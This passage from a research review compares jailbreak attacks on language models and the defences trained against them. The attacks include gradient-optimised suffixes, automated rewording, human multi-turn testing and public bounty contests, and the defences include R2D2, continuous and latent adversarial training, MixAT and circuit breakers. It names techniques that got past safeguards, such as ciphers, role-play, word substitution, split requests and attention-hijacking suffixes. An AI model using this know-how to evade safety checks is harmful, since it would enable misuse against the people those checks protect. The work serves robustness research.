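A paired test can still favour one attack over the other. GCG is allowed to add gibberish that a simple filter would catch, whereas PAIR has to write sentences. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, 2024) addressed this by applying the same limit to every attack on how unnatural its text could be.

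They measured unnaturalness with pairs of neighbouring tokens. From about a trillion tokens of books, websites, code and other text, they counted how often each token followed each other token. The probability of "crane" after "paper", for instance, is the number of times "paper crane" appears divided by the number of times "paper" appears, with a small correction for pairs that never occur. For a window of eight tokens, which contains seven pairs, the perplexity is

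(1/p₁ × 1/p₂ × … × 1/p₇)^(1/7)

where p₁ to p₇ are the probabilities of the seven pairs. Rare pairs make it large. An attack counts only if every window stays below 38,276, a threshold that 99.9% of ordinary text passes. Because the measure is a table of counts and not a neural network, it is the same for every target model, and anyone can see which pairs made a text fail.

The limit cut the success rate of unmodified GCG to almost zero. Boreiko and colleagues then adapted each attack to the limit, restricting GCG to token swaps that stay within it. They tested ten open models on 300 HarmBench requests. The other string attack in the table below is the random search of Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, which also wraps the request in a handwritten template.

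| Model | GCG | Random search with template | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 24% | 63% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7% | 96% | 3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0% | 81% | 5% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 30% | 91% | 27% |
| Starling 7B | 56% | 96% | 51% |
| Vicuna 13B | 60% | 95% | 17% |
| Average of all ten models | 24% | 82% | 13% |

Boreiko and colleagues conclude that attacks that optimise tokens are considerably stronger than recent attacks that use a language model to write the prompt. This reverses the pattern in which GCG fails and rewording succeeds. The result also shows that an attack can use fairly common combinations of tokens and still outperform one designed to be fluent.

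However, the conclusion depends on which rewording attack represents the group. PAIR used Mixtral 8x7B to write its prompts, and better attacker models usually write better attacks. The test included no past-tense questions, poems or prompts written by people. Boreiko and colleagues also gave every target the safety instructions that Meta wrote for Llama 2, which may have lowered PAIR's success rate more than GCG's. Without the perplexity limit, PAIR succeeded on 19% of requests to Vicuna 13B, compared with 47.5% in HarmBench, while GCG's rates were almost the same, at 70% and 67%. The two studies used different mixtures of requests, so the instructions are only one possible reason for PAIR's lower rate.

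When Boreiko and colleagues lowered the threshold so that only 95% of ordinary text would pass, the success rate of even random search hardly rose above 25% on Llama 2 7B. A threshold strict enough to hinder string attacks would also inconvenience more users.

The results for Llama 3.2 1B are the most useful for interpreting GCG scores. GCG never succeeded against this model and PAIR rarely did, so on those two scores it appears to resist both kinds of attack. But random search with a template succeeded on 81% of the same requests, so the model clearly isn't robust, and its low scores on GCG and PAIR reflect the limits of those attacks more than the model's resistance. Random search with a template combines readable text with an optimised string, so it is not clear which of the two this model is weak against.

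This weakens the evidence from any correlation between attack scores, including the ones calculated from HarmBench. Across the ten models in this study, a similar calculation gives a rank correlation between GCG and PAIR of 0.56 under the perplexity limit and 0.70 without it. Both are higher than in HarmBench, but if both attacks fail on a model because their searches are weak, their scores will be similar even though neither attack has properly tested it.

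### Stronger searches and human attackers

Nasr and colleagues responded to the problem of weak attacks by adapting the attack to every defence. The 12 defences they tested, against jailbreaks and prompt injection, fall into four groups: those that add protective instructions to the prompt, train the model on known attacks, use a separate model to detect attacks, or rely on a secret the attacker is not supposed to know.

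The attacks also came from four families:

- a gradient-based search
- reinforcement learning, in which a language model writes attacks and learns from their scores
- a search in which a language model repeatedly alters the most successful attacks
- human attackers, recruited through an online competition with more than 500 participants

A standard set of attacks succeeded 2% of the time against one defence, while the adapted search succeeded 96% of the time. The most resistant of the four detectors let through 71% of attacks. According to Nasr and colleagues, gradient-based attacks on text are unreliable because the space of possible prompts is vast and small changes in wording have large, unpredictable effects.

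They do, however, compare the two attacks directly on one defence, RPO, which adds an optimised instruction meant to make the model refuse harmful requests. Reinforcement learning succeeded against it 98% of the time and the gradient-based attack 96%, so a defence can fail almost completely against both kinds of search. Because this was only one instruction-based defence, the result is not evidence that GCG would do equally well against the largest chatbots.

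Nasr and colleagues picked the attack they thought most likely to work against each defence. They also used different test requests for different defences and warn against comparing the resulting numbers. Their results therefore can't be used to measure whether different kinds of resistance are correlated, which was not their aim.

On a selected set of tasks and defences, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded on every one. The human result combines the efforts of many people, so a typical person wouldn't necessarily beat the program.

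*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) compares human attackers, GCG and PAIR more directly. Experienced testers working for Scale AI attacked four defences, all built on the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, which removes many of the differences between developers that complicate HarmBench. The testers saw only a chat window and could continue a conversation for several turns. Up to three of them tried each of 240 HarmBench requests, with a limit of 30 minutes each.

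| Defence | GCG | PAIR | Any of six automated attacks | Human testers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 2.9% | 5.4% | 8.3% | 51.7% |
| LAT | 2.9% | 5.8% | 10.0% | 75.4% |
| DERTA | 35.0% | 29.6% | 68.3% | 87.9% |
| Cygnet | 0% | 0% | 0% | 70.4% |

In their summary, Li and colleagues say that humans succeeded more than 70% of the time against defences that automated attacks beat at single-digit rates. That is accurate for LAT and Cygnet, but the human success rate against RR was below 70%, and DERTA was already weak against automated attacks. The 0% automated success rates for Cygnet come from its developers' paper, which may have used different system instructions, so Li and colleagues advise against comparing them directly with the human result.

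GCG and PAIR gave broadly similar results on these defences. Both had little success against RR, LAT and Cygnet, and much more against DERTA. If PAIR represented all rephrasing, this would suggest that the two kinds of resistance go together when the underlying model is the same. But Cygnet scored better than RR against the automated attacks, and human testers still had more success against Cygnet, so similar results from two attacks do not always predict how well a model resists people.

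Multiple turns probably explain much of the gap. About 92% of the successful human attacks on HarmBench requests needed more than one turn, whereas the automated attacks had to succeed in a single prompt. Testers could change their approach after each refusal, lead up to a request gradually or ask the model to transform an earlier answer, which is more than rewording. Low success rates for GCG and PAIR therefore do not imply resistance to human conversation. However, the study had no condition in which people could send only one message, so it is unclear how well they would have done with a single reworded request.

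The evaluation was slightly stricter for the humans, whose successes counted only if GPT-4o and at least one reviewer other than the tester both accepted them. Li and colleagues believe their figures are conservative. A real attacker who wanted only one answer could also spend much longer than 30 minutes on it.

The ranking of the attacks by success rate can also change with the task. Li and colleagues tested another version of Llama 3, which had undergone "unlearning", a procedure meant to remove dangerous knowledge instead of teaching refusal. GCG recovered the answers to 9.3% of 43 biosecurity questions, PAIR to 2.3% and human testers to 51.2%. The difference between GCG and PAIR is only three questions, and the testers had no fixed time limit for this task.

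### Public tests of deployed systems

Commercial chatbots often have further protection around the model. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, for example, are additional models that check what users type and what the chatbot writes. Anthropic trains them on examples generated from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. Public attempts to get past this protection provide some evidence about which attacks people find useful, but they test the classifiers as well as the chatbot's own refusals.

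*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first contest, which offered up to $15,000 for a "universal" jailbreak, an approach that works on nearly every question in a subject. The jailbreak had to obtain answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. About 183 people took an active part and spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it. None of the jailbreaks in their 113 reports obtained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give.

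In the most successful reports, participants mainly either paraphrased harmful questions to look innocent or requested very long answers, which were more likely to include some of the details that the automatic grader checked for. Sharma and colleagues think that both strategies mostly exploited the grader. They later tried a sample of the contest prompts on a model with no safety training, and these succeeded only about 16% of the time. They suggest that many participants had changed the meaning of the question, so even a fully cooperative model would not have supplied the forbidden information. Ordinary safety training reduced the rate to about 14%, and the classifiers reduced it to 0.5%.

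During this contest the system refused about 44% of normal traffic, which was too often for practical use. Anthropic then built a version that added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate and opened it to the public for a week in February 2025. According to Anthropic's web article *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people took part and four got it to answer all eight questions about chemical weapons, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

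The most successful approaches were codes and ciphers, role-play, replacing sensitive words with harmless ones, and prompt injection. Role-play is a reframing and word replacement is close to paraphrase, but ciphers are neither. The article does not mention gradient-based strings, which does not show that the system resists them better than role-play, because participants did not have Claude's weights and so could not compute its gradients. They could have transferred strings from other models, but people competing for a prize had good reason to choose methods they could adjust using feedback from the system itself.

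Later work shows that which attacks succeed depends on how the defence is built. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that the original system was weak against requests split into innocent-looking pieces and answers in coded language. It checked inputs and outputs separately, so a coded answer could look harmless without the question that explained the code. They replaced it with a classifier that reads both together.

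They also found that such disguises can make a model less capable. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, but 32.3% and 49% under two of these disguises. An attack that gets past the defence may therefore still yield a poor answer.

Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that testers made 198,000 attempts on the final version of the new system, over about 1,700 hours, without finding a universal jailbreak. An intermediate version had also appeared to withstand the organised contest, but experts working outside the contest found universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools.

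In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) announced a fully automated method for developing universal jailbreaks, which it believes is the first automated attack to succeed against Constitutional Classifiers. The only feedback the method requires is whether the system blocks an input. People had found at most one universal jailbreak in two earlier contests, but those results did not guarantee resistance to an automated search, even one without gradients.

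The rules of a contest also influence its results. Anthropic made its public test easier by telling participants whether an answer was detailed enough, which a real attacker would have to find out by following the instructions. It also left the classifiers unchanged throughout the week, whereas it could update a working product after detecting an attack. A prize for a universal method discourages people from perfecting an attack that works on only one question, even though some attackers might need only one answer.

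Public reports give an even less balanced sample. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, points out that social media can make jailbreaking look very easy while some company papers make it look hard. People rarely post failed attempts, and companies choose which tests to describe. Records of real misuse would also be selective, since they can include only cases that someone detected. If such records contained many role-play prompts and no gradient-based strings, the most likely reason would be that anyone can write a role-play prompt, while computing gradients requires access to a model's weights and some technical skill.

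## Training against one kind of attack and testing on the other

A correlation across models can't show whether the two kinds of resistance share a mechanism or both result from a developer's general effort on safety. Training experiments come closer, because researchers can measure how well other attacks work on the same model before and after training it to resist one attack. If resistance to GCG and resistance to rewording are the same property, training against either attack should improve resistance to both.

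A model can resist every attack by refusing all requests, or by losing so much capability that its harmful answers are useless. So even when training improves resistance to both attacks, each trained model's responses to harmless requests still need checking.

### R2D2, a model trained on GCG strings

R2D2, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced alongside HarmBench, is the best-known model trained against GCG. The main obstacle was cost, since GCG needed about 20 minutes to produce one string for a model with 7 billion parameters. Mazeika and colleagues saved time by keeping a pool of 180 harmful requests with strings attached, and improving the strings a little at a time as the model changed. Each of the 500 training steps ran as follows:

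1. Draw 8 requests, with their strings, from the pool.
2. Run 5 steps of GCG on each string against the current model.
3. Update the model to reduce the loss below.

L = −log(1 − p(t | x)) − log p(refusal | x) + L_chat

Here x is the request with its string, t is the agreeable opening that GCG optimizes the string to produce, and "refusal" is a fixed refusal sentence. The loss rises as t becomes more likely or the refusal less likely. L_chat is the ordinary training loss on harmless conversations and keeps the model useful. Every 50 steps, the program reset a fifth of the strings to keep the pool varied.

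Mazeika and colleagues started from the base version of Mistral 7B. They compare R2D2 with Zephyr 7B, a chatbot that other developers built from the same base without GCG strings. The table gives ASRs for all 400 text requests in HarmBench and for the 200 plain ones:

| Attack | Zephyr, all | R2D2, all | Zephyr, plain | R2D2, plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (direct request) | about 65% | 14.2% | 83.0% | 1.0% |
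| GCG | 69.5% | 5.5% | 90.5% | 0.0% |
| Handwritten jailbreak templates | 66.0% | 13.6% | 83.4% | 5.2% |
| Persuasion | 32.9% | 24.3% | 31.1% | 20.7% |
| PAIR | 58.8% | 48.0% | 70.0% | 57.5% |
| TAP | 66.5% | 60.8% | 83.0% | 76.5% |

Training on GCG strings nearly eliminated GCG's success but reduced TAP's by less than six points. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that broad protection may require training on several different attacks.

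The result for handwritten templates is more encouraging. Like GCG, a template leaves the wording of the harmful request alone, but surrounds it with role-play or instructions. PAIR, TAP and persuasion rewrite the request itself. R2D2 may have learned to refuse when it sees a bluntly worded harmful request, whatever text surrounds it. It must have learned more than that, though, because it also resisted another HarmBench attack, in which a language model writes new prompts without seeing the target's replies. That attack succeeded 60.0% of the time on Zephyr and 7.2% of the time on R2D2, so a rewritten prompt had to be fairly good to get past R2D2.

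Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, noticed that R2D2's refusals also depended on grammar. It refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?", and they saw the same difference with a harmful request. They attribute this to the training requests, which were mostly commands. But when they rewrote 40 harmful requests politely, R2D2's ASR was only 12.5%, though they found that the judge had missed several harmful answers. R2D2 also answered only 42.5% of 40 harmless commands, which means that part of its resistance to GCG was a general reluctance to follow commands.

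### Whether R2D2 started too weak

R2D2 was trained from a base model that had not been taught to refuse. Its failures under rewording might therefore reflect limited safety training overall, and a model that had already learned to refuse might have improved against both attacks.

R2D2 refused 99% of plain requests, which counts against the simplest version of this explanation, because it shows that the model had learned to refuse. It lacked the ability to recognise the same requests in other words, which also fits its 98% ASR on past-tense questions. A narrower version is harder to rule out. R2D2 learned to refuse from one pool of requests and one fixed refusal sentence, and a model with broader safety training might have kept its resistance to rewording while GCG training added something new. Llama 2 7B, which had ordinary safety training, resists PAIR much better than GCG, the opposite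 of R2D2, but the two models differ in too many ways for this comparison to settle the question.

R2D2's exact weakness to PAIR is also uncertain. Xhonneux and colleagues give an ASR of 40% in their text and 60% in their table. *MixAT* (2025), a study of several kinds of adversarial training, found 7.5% on 40 HarmBench requests and 87.5% on 40 harmful requests from another dataset, XSTest. Small differences in PAIR scores mean little here, because the results depend on which model writes the prompts, and with 40 requests a single success changes the ASR by 2.5 points.

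### Small changes to word vectors

Instead of searching for tokens, a developer can attack a model's embeddings directly. Xhonneux and colleagues call their version of this continuous adversarial training, or CAT. For each harmful request, the program looks for a small change δᵢ to the vector of each token i that makes a harmful answer as likely as possible:

maximise log p(harmful answer | E(x) + δ), with ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε for every token i

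E(x) stands for the request's vectors and ε limits how far each one can move. For Mistral 7B, ε was 5% of the average length of a word vector. The program then updates the model to refuse despite the change. Ten steps of gradient ascent are enough because vectors can move smoothly. Xhonneux and colleagues count about 166 million passes through the model to train R2D2 and 234,000 to train CAT.

The altered vectors usually correspond to no actual text, so this training uses neither added strings nor rewordings. If it protects against both, that is evidence that the two kinds of resistance share something. Xhonneux and colleagues found that it protected every model against GCG, but results under PAIR were uneven. On Gemma 2B, GCG's success rate fell from 70% to 5% and PAIR's from 27.5% to 15%. On Mistral 7B, GCG's fell from 87.5% to 17.5%, but PAIR's only from 90% to 77.5%. On Phi-3-mini, GCG's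 fell from 25% to 5%, and PAIR's stayed at 40%.

Attack success against Zephyr fell from 75% to 5% under GCG and from 87.5% to 10% under PAIR. But the trained Zephyr also refused 217 of 5,700 ordinary multiple-choice exam questions, compared with 20 for the trained Mistral and none for either model before training. Some of Zephyr's protection against PAIR may therefore have come from refusing too much.

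That explanation doesn't work for one version of Phi-3-mini. Xhonneux and colleagues also trained the model with CAPO, a variant of the method that rewards it for preferring the safe answer to the harmful one by a set margin. This reduced the success rates of both GCG and PAIR to 0%, and the model still answered 90% of harmless commands and refused only two exam questions. The same kind of perturbation hadn't reduced PAIR's success rate under a different training loss, so transfer depends on more than the attack used in training.

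More recent results favour a shared property. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, applied CAT to six models and tested each on 100 harmful requests. They also measured how often a judge preferred the model's answers to ordinary questions over those of an older reference model:

| Model | GCG, before and after | PAIR, before and after | Answers preferred, before and after |
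|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 84.6% → 12.6% | 64.4% → 7.8% | 76.9% → 36.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 74.6% → 7.4% | 56.0% → 12.2% | 91.0% → 15.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 41.0% → 23.6% | 24.2% → 13.4% | 86.7% → 67.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.2% → 3.4% | 41.8% → 5.0% | 86.0% → 45.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.2% → 20.6% | 46.2% → 15.2% | 91.1% → 77.1% |
| Gemma 2B | 41.8% → 18.0% | 21.0% → 4.4% | 64.0% → 41.8% |

PAIR's success fell on all six models, and on four of them it fell by a larger proportion than GCG's. The last column weakens this result. Mistral's answers became so much worse that it may have lost the ability to give a harmful answer that the judge would count. This could also be why PAIR failed far more often against Fu and Wang's Mistral than against the one that Xhonneux and colleagues trained, although the two studies used different versions of the model. Qwen2.5 is the most convincing case, because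 it kept most of its usefulness while the success of both attacks fell by about two thirds.

Fu and Wang also propose a version of CAT that preserves more usefulness on some models. On Vicuna, it raised the share of answers that the judge preferred from 36.7% to 65.1%, but PAIR's success rate also rose, from 7.8% to 16.0%. GCG's success rate rose much less, from 12.6% to 16.4%. On this model, at least, some of the original CAT's protection against rewording seems to have come from making the model less useful.

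Their paper also has a theory of why CAT works. They analyse a simplified transformer that reads N worked examples in its prompt and predicts the answer to a new one. The attacker may shift each of the last M examples by up to ρ, which stands in for adding a string. Fu and Wang prove that the expected error under attack is at most

C₁ (1 + Mρ²/N²) · Σσᵢ⁴ / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴) + C₂

where C₁ and C₂ are constants and the σᵢ are the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how much it stretches inputs in different directions. Training with a larger ε increases the denominator and so lowers the bound, provided the σᵢ don't grow to compensate.

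A lower bound on the worst error doesn't guarantee that the error falls. More importantly for rewording, the theorem covers only an attack that changes the end of the prompt. It therefore gives a reason to expect CAT to help against GCG, but not against PAIR, which rewrites the whole request.

### Both kinds of training on the same models

*MixAT* provides a more direct test because it includes training on rewordings as well as on perturbed vectors. The rewordings come from the persuasion techniques of Zeng and colleagues, so most of them add a reason to comply. The table shows ASRs on 40 HarmBench requests:

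| Model | Training | Direct | GCG | Persuasion | TAP | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | None | 85.0% | 85.0% | 87.5% | 85.0% | 97.5% |
| | Perturbed vectors | 0.0% | 12.5% | 25.0% | 27.5% | 55.0% |
| | Persuasion | 17.5% | 55.0% | 2.5% | 5.0% | 15.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 25.0% | 47.5% | 45.0% | 47.5% | 67.5% |
| | Perturbed vectors | 0.0% | 7.5% | 30.0% | 47.5% | 70.0% |
| | Persuasion | 22.5% | 52.5% | 2.5% | 15.0% | 22.5% |
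| Qwen2.5 14B | None | 15.0% | 70.0% | 57.5% | 75.0% | 82.5% |
| | Perturbed vectors | 2.5% | 5.0% | 30.0% | 62.5% | 72.5% |
| | Persuasion | 5.0% | 67.5% | 10.0% | 27.5% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | None | 10.0% | 70.0% | 60.0% | 87.5% | 97.5% |
| | Perturbed vectors | 0.0% | 12.5% | 27.5% | 40.0% | 65.0% |
| | Persuasion | 17.5% | 80.0% | 35.0% | 80.0% | 92.5% |

On Llama 3 8B, training against one kind of attack gave almost no protection against the other. Training on perturbed vectors cut GCG's success rate from 47.5% to 7.5% but didn't reduce TAP's or PAIR's. GCG's success rate didn't fall after training on persuasion, which cut PAIR's from 67.5% to 22.5%. The pattern was much the same on Qwen2.5 14B. Both models refused at least three quarters of direct requests before the extra training, so a low initial refusal rate can't explain these results, though it might explain R2D2's.

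Zephyr, which answered 85% of direct requests before training, became more resistant to every attack under either kind of training. When a model rarely refuses, learning to refuse at all helps it against every attack. Gains against both kinds of attack are therefore weaker evidence of a shared mechanism when the starting model had little safety training.

The transfer was also stronger in one direction. Training on perturbed vectors reduced the success rate of persuasion on all four models and halved TAP's success rate on the largest. Training on persuasion didn't help against GCG on any of the three models that initially refused most direct requests. The image research found a similar asymmetry between pixel changes and semantic attacks.

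The scores are noisy, especially for PAIR. When the researchers ran PAIR three times against one version of Zephyr trained on perturbed vectors, it succeeded 42.5%, 17.5% and 5.0% of the time. GCG's success rate ranged only from 5.0% to 7.5%. The change from 67.5% to 70.0% on Llama 3 is therefore not evidence that training made PAIR more effective. The differences of 40 points or more are harder to attribute to chance, particularly since GCG's success rate drops sharply on every model.

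PAIR was probably also a stronger attack here than in Fu and Wang's tests. Before any extra training, it succeeded on 82.5% of requests to Qwen2.5 14B, compared with 46.2% for the 7-billion-parameter version in their study. Training on perturbed vectors might stop weak rewordings but not strong ones, which would explain why the two sets of results differ.

### Combining the two

MixAT, the method the study is named after, trains on both changes at once. In about half of the training batches, it rewrites each harmful request with a persuasion technique and then perturbs the vectors of the rewritten text. In the other batches, it perturbs the original request. A variant called DualAT trains on reworded requests and on perturbed original requests, but never perturbs a reworded request.

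On Llama 3 8B, MixAT reduced the success rate of persuasion attacks to 0% and of TAP and PAIR to 2.5% each. Before training, 90% of requests succeeded under at least one of the researchers' attacks, which include direct requests. Training on perturbed vectors alone lowered this to 82.5%, training on persuasion alone to 70%, DualAT to 37.5% and MixAT to 25%.

They then varied the proportion of persuasive examples on Zephyr. With no such examples, at least one attack succeeded on 75% of requests. With 10%, that rate fell to 22.5% for MixAT and 47.5% for DualAT. MixAT did better than DualAT at eight of the nine mixtures from 10% to 90%, so stacking the changes helped more than training on each separately. An attacker can stack them too, and training on each separately includes no examples of the combination.

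GCG remained MixAT's main weakness. It succeeded on 22.5% of requests to Llama 3, three times its rate after training on perturbed vectors alone. Adding GCG strings to a tenth of the training mix cut the rate to 2.5%, but training took nearly eight times as long. The need to train on GCG itself is some evidence that resistance to gradient-based attacks and resistance to rephrasing are not the same property.

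These gains came with many refusals of harmless requests. Llama 3 originally answered 98% of 250 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. After MixAT it answered 40%, compared with 48.4% after training on perturbed vectors and 84.4% after training on persuasion. A chatbot that refused so many harmless requests would frustrate its users, although *MixAT* describes its method as the best trade-off between robustness and usefulness. Zephyr still answered 74% after MixAT.

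### Defences inside the model

Latent adversarial training makes its changes deeper inside the model than CAT does. The method used in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) alters the activations in the model's hidden layers, the intermediate results of its computation, to push it towards a harmful answer, then trains it to give a harmless one anyway. As with CAT, the size of the change is limited to keep the problem manageable.

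On models that already refused, its effects carried over to rewording more consistently than CAT's did. In *MixAT*'s tests of the released version of Llama 3 8B with this training, GCG's success rate fell from 47.5% to 0% and PAIR's from 67.5% to 20%. When the researchers repeated the training, the results were weaker, at 17.5% for GCG and 37.5% for PAIR. On Qwen2.5 14B, GCG fell from 70% to 27.5% and PAIR from 82.5% to 42.5%. Zephyr was an exception, with PAIR still succeeding 85% of the time. Over-refusal was also milder than with CAT. Qwen answered 78.8% of the borderline harmless requests after this training, compared with 52.4% after CAT.

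One possible reason is that an added string and a rewritten request look very different as input but have more similar effects later in the computation. Training the hidden layers would then give some protection against both kinds of attack. These results are compatible with this explanation but don't test it, because the two methods also use different training losses.

Circuit breakers also work on activations. A developer fine-tunes the model so that its internal activations become scrambled when it starts to produce harmful material, which should stop the answer whatever attack prompted it. Li and colleagues tested circuit breakers (labelled RR) and latent adversarial training (LAT). GCG and PAIR rarely succeeded against either, but human testers, mostly working over several turns, succeeded more than half the time. Defences of this kind can therefore make both GCG and automated rewording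 less successful while leaving a model vulnerable to persistent human attackers.

### Training for the same answer

Consistency training is the most literal application of the idea of a shared property. In the Google DeepMind study *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) trained models to respond to a disguised request as they would to the plain one. If a model refuses "Explain how to fold a paper crane" but answers it inside a role-play, the researchers record the refusal and fine-tune the model to also give it in the role-play. Because the target answers come from the model itself, nobody has to write new ones when the developer's policy changes.

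They made the disguised versions by adding role-play, prefixes, suffixes or long lists of harmless requests, and kept between 830 and 1,330 cases in which the disguise had worked. For Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning switched off, this training cut the jailbreak success rate on the ClearHarm dataset from 67.8% to 2.9%. The test included jailbreaks absent from the training. The model also answered substantially fewer harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. It answered 75.5% of them across two other datasets.

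A second version trains the model to match activations instead of answers. Jailbreaks succeeded against it 38.1% of the time on average, compared with 5.7% for matching answers, but the model still answered 88.3% of the harmless requests.

These experiments did not test whether consistency training helps against GCG. The training data included suffixes, but the main results come from fixed sets of jailbreak prompts. A model can refuse every suffix in a fixed set and still fail against a new one optimised on its updated weights. The closest available evidence is the persuasion training in *MixAT*, which gave no protection against GCG on models with prior safety training. Irpan and colleagues also trained Gemma models, whose weights are public, so other researchers could repeat the training and run GCG on the resulting models.

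The method also assumes that the disguise should not change the answer, but some reframings should change it. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that a model might learn to ignore too much.

### Defences that change or screen the input

Some defences, by design, provide only one of the two kinds of resistance. Perplexity filters stop ordinary GCG strings but let fluent requests through. For example, the limit Boreiko and colleagues set on unnatural text barely affected PAIR's success on Vicuna 13B.

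*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* presents SmoothLLM, a defence that relies on the fragility of optimised strings. It makes several copies of the user's prompt, randomly changes some characters in each, runs the model on every copy, and goes by the majority of the responses. If each character has a 10% chance of changing, the chance that an 80-character attack string survives intact in a given copy is 0.9⁸⁰, or about 1 in 4,600. Some strings will still work with a few characters wrong, but most of their optimisation is lost. By contrast, a request for paper-crane instructions is still clear with three or four typing errors, and so is a story that contains the request.

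A developer can also have another language model paraphrase each prompt before it reaches the chatbot. The paraphrase would normally drop or garble a meaningless string, but a faithful paraphrase would keep a persuasive argument or a fictional setting because it is part of the prompt's meaning.

All of these defences protect the system without changing the model's weights. GCG may almost never succeed against a chatbot behind a perplexity filter, even though the same strings would work on the model directly. An attacker who knows about the filter can also adapt the attack, as Boreiko and colleagues did with GCG.

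In *MixAT*'s tests on Llama 3 8B, adding RPO's optimised protective instruction clearly protected the model less against GCG, a gradient-based attack, than against rewriting. The success rates of two rewriting attacks fell, from 47.5% to 15% for TAP and from 67.5% to 35% for PAIR, while GCG's rose from 47.5% to 60%. That rise is five requests out of 40 and may be chance.

### Reasoning before answering

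Reasoning before answering might help a model work out the real meaning of a disguised request or recognize that an added string is irrelevant to the question. The results are mixed. Reasoning may have helped GPT-OSS-20B resist GCG, though less so for requests for harmful scripts. Harmful requests rephrased as past-tense questions often worked on OpenAI's first reasoning models.

Neither result separates the effect of reasoning from that of the rest of a model's training. Hofer and colleagues come closer by comparing two versions of Qwen3-235B. The reasoning version resisted transferred GCG strings only slightly better than the standard one. Those strings accompanied planted instructions, so the comparison is weak evidence about reworded harmful requests, where the model has to judge what the user is asking for.

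## What the two kinds of attack do inside the model

Training experiments can show whether protection against one attack carries over to another, but not why. Latent adversarial training, for example, may protect against both GCG and rewording because the two have similar effects inside the model. To check such explanations, researchers examine a model's activations while it processes each attack. Their results suggest that many attacks ultimately weaken the same tendency to refuse, but in different ways.

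### How researchers read activations

At each layer, a model represents each token as a list of numbers, h. In Llama 3.1 8B the list has 4,096 entries. To look for a signal related to refusal, researchers run the model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, then compare the averages:

r = (average h for harmful requests) − (average h for harmless requests)

Researchers call r a direction. The cosine similarity between r and the activations for a new prompt measures how strongly the signal is present. It ranges from 1 (pointing the same way) through 0 (unrelated) to −1 (opposite). If paper folding were the forbidden subject, "Explain how to fold a paper crane" should score high and "Explain how to bake bread" should score low.

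A linear probe is also used to find a signal in h, but it is trained on labelled examples. It computes σ(w·h + b), where w is a learned vector, b is a learned number, and σ converts the sum into a probability, such as the chance that the model will refuse.

A direction or probe that predicts refusal may only reflect something that accompanies refusal, such as violent vocabulary. Researchers test for a causal link by steering, which means altering the activations along the direction while the model runs and checking whether its behaviour changes. If adding the direction r makes the model refuse to explain bread baking, and removing r stops it refusing questions about cranes, then the direction plays some part in refusal.

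### A direction for refusal

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, applied this method to 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They used 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions to find candidate directions. In every model, one direction passed both steering tests, on 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. When the direction was added, Gemma 7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga because the poses might be dangerous. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) extracted refusal directions from Llama 3.1 8B and the newer Qwen3-8B, using different prompts, and checked them with the same two tests.

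Arditi and colleagues tested how an optimised string affects this direction in the smallest model, Qwen 1.8B Chat. They ran 128 harmful instructions alone, with one effective string, and with random strings of the same length. The direction was strongly present when the instructions were run alone or with random strings, but the effective string reduced it to about the level of a harmless request.

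They traced the drop to attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. The eight heads that contributed most to the refusal direction normally drew on the request, but when the effective string was present, they drew on it instead.

This test covered only one string on one model and didn't include reworded requests. Arditi and colleagues also caution that they don't know what the direction represents. It could represent harm or danger as easily as refusal.

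### How an added string takes over attention

Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) studied the attention effect on a much larger scale in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*. They made 1,200 GCG strings on Gemma 2 2B and combined them with 741 harmful instructions, then repeated the main tests on Qwen2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.1 8B.

A chat prompt ends with a few fixed marker tokens that show where the user's turn stops and the model's begins. When Ben-Tov and colleagues blocked the flow of information from the attack string to these markers, attacks that had worked almost always failed. Blocking the string's influence on other tokens only occasionally made them fail.

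They also measured how much the string contributed to the last marker. An attention layer adds up a contribution Yᵢ from each earlier token i to give a total, Y. The share that comes from a group of tokens T is

D(T) = (Σᵢ Yᵢ · Y) / ‖Y‖²

where the sum covers the tokens in T. The shares of all tokens add up to 1, so if the string's share were 0.9, the request and everything else would have a combined share of 0.1. In the upper half of the layers, GCG strings scored more than 1.5 times as high as five other kinds of added text, while the request's own share shrank. One of the five was a handwritten instruction to cooperate, so the study did compare GCG with a readable jailbreak, but not with a reworded request.

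Strings that worked on more requests tended to have larger shares, with a rank correlation of 0.55 at the most predictive layer. To test for a causal link, Ben-Tov and colleagues weakened the strongest 1% of the contributions from the user's text to the markers by 90%. GCG's success rate fell from 60% to 9% on Gemma, 16% on Qwen and 24% on Llama, while scores on ordinary tasks dropped by at most about two percentage points.

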